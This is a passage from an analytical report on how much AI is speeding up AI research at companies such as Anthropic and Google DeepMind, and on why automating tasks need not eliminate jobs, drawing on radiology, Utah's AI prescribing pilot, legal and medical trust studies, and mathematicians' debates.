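An average over 16 points can therefore hide a stronger loop at the end. Suppose that the uplift at Anthropic really did rise from fourfold to twelvefold during 2026. This tripling of research productivity would put the strength of the recent loop above 1 if the models had gained fewer than about seven ECI points in the meantime, but it would still be below 1 if they had gained more. Self-reports are too unreliable to settle this, but a company could estimate the loop's strength by measuring its researchers' output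 before and after each new model.

Davidson, who published a simulation of an intelligence explosion in 2025, divides the loop in a similar way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable models have increased research labour much more than Davidson expected. The extra labour also seems to have doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of compute, which is evidence against the view that labour can hardly substitute for compute. But Davidson thinks a shortage could still appear later. Tadepalli's argument, published two weeks afterwards, weakens the evidence about substitution, because if a company also buys more chips for its experiments, its progress doesn't show how far labour could have gone without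 them.

### Google's figures

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

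This is a counterexample to the assumption that automating coding necessarily speeds up research. If coding is only a small part of the work, AI can write nearly all the code without much effect on the pace of research, as Amdahl's law implies. The two companies may also be at different stages. By August, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Google's 88 percent counts code changes, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but people remain involved in most of the work at both companies.

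By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His account differs from the October report, but both could be accurate if AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn, or if AI helped the company release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. The October report is the stronger evidence because it included measurements. Together with METR's lower figure for all developers, it suggests that a clear acceleration at Anthropic may not yet extend to the whole industry.

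### Feeling faster and being faster

Many estimates of research uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them, and people can misjudge this badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR demonstrated the problem. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

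The trial tested early-2025 tools on large projects where the developers already had years of experience, so its result is weak evidence about today's agents. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, but both results were also consistent with no effect.

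METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones where AI would have helped most. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without AI, which a fair comparison requires.

Researchers have therefore returned to surveys, despite their faults. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold figure at Anthropic. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. These faults show that a small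 internal survey is weak evidence, but they do not show that later estimates of uplift are too high, because the staff survey was about whether a model could automate research.

Measures of output have different problems and can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has sped up only the coding. If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, the researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. If each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the gain is about 1.8 times. Both figures assume that the extra lines are as useful as the old ones.

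A newer kind of trial lets every participant use AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

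This is close to the measurement that Cunningham and colleagues need, because it compares two models of known capability on the same work. If the models were fewer than about four ECI points apart, the gain would be more than 15 percent per point. One optimisation task is too little for a general estimate, particularly because AI tends to be good at making code run faster and a computer can measure the result immediately. The design could also work for harder tasks, including some that take weeks.

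### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If AI only ran experiments faster, human judgement about which ones to run would soon become the bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI's judgement in *TasteVal* by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. They compared the model's work with the best attempt on each problem by the 24 human experts they recruited.

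Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that it overtook the best of these experts around the middle of 2026. This matters for the chip shortage because a researcher who needs fewer experiments gets more from the same hardware. By Greenblatt's formula, making compute 2.3 times as effective would speed up software progress by about 45 percent with no extra labour.

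This is some of the best evidence against the claim that research judgement will remain exclusive to humans. But eight problems are a small sample, and test problems need results that researchers can score. The ability to decide which new direction deserves a year of a company's compute is much harder to test, because nobody can repeat the year with a different choice. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise sixteenfold in a year, but a trend of less than one year is a weak basis for that forecast.

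Other tests also show progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. They also report low pass rates on complex debugging problems, so progress has been uneven. Drawing on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

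### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who know more about the latest systems but also have a financial interest in their success.

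The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Forecasts from that time now look cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its lowest plausible figure, 1.3, is at the top of it.

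Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves. Outsiders needed the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models to see that the faster pace there had continued.

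## Why doing tasks is not the same as doing a job

Google's October report suggested that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Many economists expect something similar in law, medicine and management, where they think AI will take over more and more tasks while most skilled workers keep their jobs but spend their time differently. They argue that some parts of a job are hard to hand over to AI, and that speeding up the rest can make workers more valuable.

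### What a list of tasks leaves out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but nobody can write instructions for it. The economist David Autor later used this idea to explain why computers took over bookkeeping long before they could recognise a face. Programmers had to spell out every rule for the computer, and much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody can state as rules.

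Machine learning has weakened this barrier, because a system can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. But it still needs examples, and few exist for most jobs. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) asks whether economists can keep thinking of AI as automating tasks or need a richer notion of a job.

Other knowledge is easy to put into words, but nobody has done so. An accountant may know that one client always pays late in August and that another keeps the real stock figures in a notebook. To learn such things, an AI agent would have to ask, or read the emails and sit in on the meetings. This is a weaker barrier than tacit knowledge, since a company can choose to give an agent that access.

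Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. Barristers who read the evidence themselves, for example, may cross-examine better. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, models this effect. It finds that automating the first few tasks in a group of such linked tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the others, and that automating the rest adds much more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered.

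### Checking the work

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it instantly, a person takes 15 minutes to check the draft, and one draft in five is so bad that the person has to write the report by hand anyway. The average report then takes 27 minutes, so the work goes about 2.2 times as fast. If checking took 45 minutes, the average would be 57 minutes, and using the AI would save only three minutes per report.

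Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are real.

The cases that AI cannot handle may take the most labour. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much labour the exceptions need. If 90 percent of insurance claims are routine but the other 10 percent take up half of the staff's time, automating every routine claim saves only half of that time.

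A system can also be good on average but too unreliable to work alone. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent a step, that rises to 90 percent. The calculation is pessimistic because agents can catch some of their own mistakes. But even if only a tenth of the finished jobs are faulty, an employer who doesn't know which ones may have to check them all.

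### O-ring jobs

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because one kind of component, a rubber seal called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after it. In the simplest version, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task, and the qualities multiply:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If workers do each of ten tasks 95 percent as well as possible, the product keeps only 60 percent of its full value. If they do each task 99 percent as well as possible, it keeps 90 percent. Extra workers cannot make up for poor quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

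Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI. In their model a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model step by step. If a job has n tasks and a machine does k of them, output is:

Y = θ^k × (a × h/(n−k))^(n−k)

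Suppose that a job has four tasks and that output is the product of their qualities. A worker spends two hours on each task and achieves a quality of 1, so output is 1. A machine then takes over two tasks, which lets the worker spend four hours on each of the others. If quality rises in proportion to hours, the worker does those tasks twice as well. Even if the machine's work is only 60 percent as good as the worker's was, output rises by 44 percent, to 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44, and the worker may now earn more.

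Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. They also find that companies may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

The example depends heavily on quality rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a negotiation is unlikely to get terms twice as good. If doubling the time improved quality by only a quarter, output in the example would fall by 44 percent instead of rising.

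Imas adds that employers have a stronger reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because they save the whole wage only once every task is automated. A management consultant has at least seven or eight connected tasks, while a long-haul truck driver has mainly one. Imas therefore worries more about the driver, although the consultant has the higher exposure score.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by:

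(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP, which is half of all labour income.

| Elasticity | Rise in GDP from infinite software | Rise in GDP from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
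| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate. The gains are small because people still have to do everything else, from wiring houses to running kindergartens. The table also shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. The same kind of uncertainty divides researchers over compute for AI experiments. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about future growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

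Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

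These results are preliminary and use ChatGPT's answers to measure how quickly companies automated tasks in the past. The answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Will customers buy more?

A modest rise in GDP could still involve large changes in who has work. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a job's hours ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 28: 20 for the part AI cannot do and 8 for the rest. Each worker therefore produces about 3.6 times as much. However fast AI gets at the rest, the 20 hours remain, so output per worker can never exceed five times its original level.

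The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls in line with the labour needed, customers buy 3.6^e times as much. Since each unit needs only 1/3.6 of the labour, employment is multiplied by:

3.6^(e−1)

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in employment when AI is ten times faster | Change at the fivefold limit |
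|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 percent | −80 percent |
| 0.5 | −47 percent | −55 percent |
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.5 | +89 percent | +124 percent |

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, AI could cut employment by more than half even if it never does the last fifth of the job. So even if some tasks always need people, most workers will keep their jobs only if demand also grows enough. That is more plausible for some services than others. Many people who now go without legal advice might buy it if it were cheaper, but a household would still file only one tax return a year if tax preparation were cheaper.

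The formula includes only labour costs, which makes its result too optimistic. If wages make up half the price and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 36 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then roughly double. Since each unit needs 72 percent less labour, employment falls by about 45 percent.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans replies that this depends on demand and on which work is left. He cites research by Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the simple parts of a job. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the job becomes harder to qualify for, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the hardest part, more people can do what remains, so employment can rise while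 wages fall.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make many of these points in a framework they call "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish three stages: invention, such as a new kind of model, its application in useful products, and the diffusion of those products. Electricity went through the same stages. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

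They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's.

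The claim is most convincing as an argument against sudden change. A law firm cannot reorganise on the day a model passes a test, because it first has to find out where the model fails and who should check its work. Electricity may be a poor guide to how long reorganising takes, though, because factories needed new wiring and often new buildings, whereas an office can get an AI agent through an update to software it already uses. A capable agent could also help with the reorganisation.

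### Ten years of radiology

Radiology should have been an easy profession to automate, since scans are digital and researchers can score a model's answers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

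Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them were built to detect one condition in one type of scan, and about 60 percent were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Some models' performance fell by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers tested them on scans from other hospitals.

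Good test results had already proved misleading with an earlier generation of software. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without the prompts found 68 percent.

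Meanwhile the profession has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active US radiologists has risen by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and a recruiting site counted 7,469 openings in May 2026. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6 percent of them, down from 98.4 percent. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

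One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI read every image instantly, these radiologists could handle about 56 percent more patients, so demand would have to rise by that much to keep them all employed. Radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans could handle far more.

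Demand has grown that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per insured American rose 60 percent, partly because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

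Radiologists' high pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because their supply is restricted. Marit Health, a company that writes about doctors' pay, notes that in 1997 Congress froze the number of training places funded by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Only six of the first 200 new places after 2021 went to diagnostic radiology. With so many vacancies, AI could take over much of radiologists' work before anyone lost a job.

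Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and is somewhat reassured that the profession has survived. But only about half of American radiologists use AI at all, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The first ten years therefore mainly show how slowly a technology can spread, and much less about what happens to radiologists once AI does most of the reading. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI.

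The software is now taking on more of that reading:

- In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval, to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes.
- In September it cleared software that looks for several kinds of chest abnormality using one general model, according to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*.
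- That month a company called Vara received European certification for software that can report normal breast scans without a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The certification covers 32 countries.

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospital system, has said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's article disputes this and argues that replacing them would shift the risk to patients. The great majority of breast screening scans are normal, so the European clinics that adopt Vara's software could be a much better test of what happens to radiologists' jobs.

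### When less of the job is left

All these arguments weaken as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. If AI could speed up 98 percent of a job's hours instead of 80 percent, output per worker could rise up to fiftyfold. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by as much as 86 percent.

With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula predicts that employment keeps rising as AI improves. But if AI learned to do the last remaining task, employers would no longer need anyone to do the job. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that white-collar workers might become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. Employers would have little reason to automate the last task while workers still did many others, but a strong reason once it was the only one left.

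The four-task example shows how much a bottleneck can protect a worker. When machines do three of the tasks, the worker spends all eight hours on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. Replacing the worker with a machine that matched only the original quality would cut output by three-quarters. But once a machine could match the improved quality, the worker would add nothing. The employer might switch before then to save the wage, which is why Gans thinks pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat.

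A bottleneck also protects the people already working in it better than those who want to join them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that when a task is automated, a company can redraw jobs to keep the senior role but eliminate the less expert one that used to do the task. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by two people who run training programmes in San Francisco, makes a similar point about medical imaging, where AI did not eliminate the profession but may be taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn.

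In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the owners of capital receive all the income if AI and other machines eventually do every task, but workers as a whole eventually receive nearly all of it if some essential tasks always need people. In the simulation that continues past trends, economic growth is almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which outcome was coming.

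## Why some work needs a human in the role

A judge's decision is binding because of the office the judge holds. If a spectator in the courtroom wrote a better judgment, it would bind nobody. Many skilled jobs are likewise social positions as well as bundles of tasks, so people might keep some of the work even after AI can do it better. In the O-ring models, by contrast, people keep a task because machines still do it badly.

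Five mechanisms could have this effect, and greater ability would overcome some of them more easily than others.

| Reason for keeping a person | What an AI lacks | Would greater ability supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and licensing | Property that a court could take, or a licence that it could lose | No, but a company can accept the liability and lawmakers can change the licensing rules |
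| Authority to decide for others | An appointment, an election or an owner's mandate | No, but the people who hold authority can sometimes delegate it |
| Trust built on relationships | A shared history and something of its own to lose | Partly, since it could remember a client for years |
| Customers' preference for a person | Sometimes only the label "human" | Sometimes, once customers have tried it |
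| Work valued for who did it | Being that person | No |

### Liability and licensing

When a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient can sue and a licensing board can end the doctor's career. Neither threat works on software, but the patient needs someone to sue, which can be a company. Suppose a wrong prescription costs $200,000 on average and an AI system gets one in every 100,000 prescriptions wrong. An insurer could cover the risk for a little over $2 a prescription, and less if the system made fewer errors.

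Licensing is a stricter barrier. If the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, software cannot legally prescribe, however accurate it is, unless the state makes an exception.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

Utah made such an exception in October 2026, when it approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Adults in Utah pay from $4.99 a month, answer questions about their medical history and scan their face with a phone. The system scores the severity of the acne and, if appropriate, issues a prescription within about 15 minutes. It can choose only from approved skin treatments, and according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, it refers severe cases to a human doctor.

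Doctors check less of the work as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, after the AI has issued them |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. The company gives a slightly different account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). It says two doctors independently approve each of the first prescriptions, second-stage reviews happen at least weekly, and the third-stage sample is 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect.

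To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, so the agreement target should be easy to meet. With so few patients, the absence of serious adverse events is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 100 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 percent. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent. This uncertainty matters less for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, than it would for blood thinners.

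A doctor's signature on a prescription normally provides both a licence and someone to hold responsible, but Utah has relaxed the licensing requirement while keeping a party liable. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's licensing rules for twelve months, only for the service a company proposed. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the AI system needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

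In January, Utah let an AI system from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but a human doctor still had to write the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said this amounted to giving "something that is not human a medical license". In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Six months later, the state let AI write first prescriptions as well as renewals.

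Acne is one of the easiest conditions to start with, and the pilot has not yet produced results. The pilot is good evidence that a licensing rule can change within a year, but weak evidence about how far regulators will go in riskier areas of medicine.

### Authority over other people

Judges, officials and managers have the authority to make decisions that other people must accept. A manager gets this authority from the owners of a business, who can hand much of it to software whenever they like. Ride-hailing apps, for example, already decide which driver is offered which trip. A judge's authority comes from a constitution or a statute, which is much harder to change. European data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

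Such rules make sense because voters can remove a politician, and a higher court can overturn a judge's decision and explain why. If an AI system had the final say, some of the politician's or judge's power would pass to the company that trained it, which nobody elected. A more capable system would not solve this problem and might worsen it, because officials would find its decisions harder to dispute.

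Appearances also matter, because people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure is fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked members of the public to rate hypothetical legal proceedings. People thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed if the AI held a hearing and gave reasons they could understand. An AI judge that did this could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. People may therefore prefer human judges partly because they usually hold hearings and give understandable reasons. But people might react differently if their own liberty were at stake.

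### Trust and persuasion

A family may keep the same solicitor for twenty years because the solicitor knows which relatives don't speak to each other and has a local reputation to protect. An AI could learn the family's history, but only the company behind it would have a reputation to lose.

Trust also affects whether people listen. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not reveal what it was sold as much as skilled salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it told customers at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. The chatbot's ability was the same in both cases, so customers must have been reacting to the disclosure. But these were unsolicited calls made several years ago, and customers may be more patient with a system they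 have chosen to use.

### Do customers want a person?

In medicine, people often say they want a human in the role. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment from either a doctor or a computer. They told both groups that the provider had been right in 82 to 85 percent of past cases. Forty percent signed up when the provider was a doctor, but only 26 percent did when it was a computer. The students seemed to worry that a computer would ignore what was unusual about them. In other experiments in the paper, the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when a doctor made the final decision.

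Having a doctor involved does not always help. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed medical advice to 2,280 people and varied only the supposed source. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from AI, or from a doctor using AI, than if they thought it came from a doctor alone.

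The evidence from law counts against the need for a human in the role. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues asked 288 people across three experiments about legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and those who did know were about equally willing to act on either. The participants were not paying for the advice or risking a real case.

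In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Of those who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. Human recruiters made all the final decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer. Stated preferences in surveys may therefore be a poor guide to what people choose when AI is convenient and works well, since many people would have guessed that an interview needs a human interviewer.

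Teaching may be more durable. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, point out that universities still teach in person even though students have long had excellent online lectures and, more recently, AI tutors. They attribute this partly to people's social nature and partly to the inertia of the education system. Inertia offers teachers less protection, because a university that kept them only out of habit could cut their jobs when money ran short.

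### Work valued for who did it

Since the late 1990s, computers have played better chess than any human, but people still watch human champions. A stronger program cannot take the champion's place, because the audience wants to see what a person can do.

Human authorship also matters to the value of some art. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 people to tell poems by famous poets from AI imitations. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people who did not know the source preferred the AI poems, but people who were told a poem was by AI rated it lower, whether or not that was true. Readers valued human authorship but could not detect it, so their preference protects poets only if buyers can find out who wrote each poem. It would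 do little for someone who writes instruction manuals.

### How mathematicians are redefining their work

Mathematicians are an unusually clear test case because in 2026 AI began to prove important theorems, which many people regarded as the core of a mathematician's job. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded with a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding. A solution used to be a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories warned that if AI companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians could stop passing ideas on to one another. Supervisors also choose problems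 to develop students' skills, and students don't develop those skills when AI solves the problems for them.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives a good example of the value of working on a problem yourself. At about 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. Looking up the answer would not have had the same effect.

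The other half of the argument is about credit. In June, sixteen researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take personal responsibility for their results and refuse to list AI as an author, The Next Web reports. Such a rule would reserve authorship for humans, much as courts reserve rulings for judges.

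Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, goes further and proposes giving no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The person would get credit only for the rest, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. This would reward real human contributions, but there would be less to credit every time the tools improved. According to Plus Magazine, Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at suggesting conjectures and definitions as well as proving theorems. Under Guo's rule, a mathematician might then get credit for little except taking responsibility.

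Etingof and Gerovitch suggest a more durable role for mathematicians, which is to interpret and teach mathematics. They expect society to keep needing people who can do this, even if AI makes most of the discoveries. They would judge mathematicians less by whether they proved a theorem first and more by their understanding, judgement and ability to explain. Hiring committees would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations than on papers. They also note that many academic posts have endowments that universities cannot easily use for anything else.

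Critics doubt that the profession has always put understanding first. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan points out that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for publishing many papers and now blame machines for being good at it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compares solving famous problems to calculating longitude at sea, a prized skill until satellites made it unnecessary. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, admits to fearing for his job but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many of the recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research.

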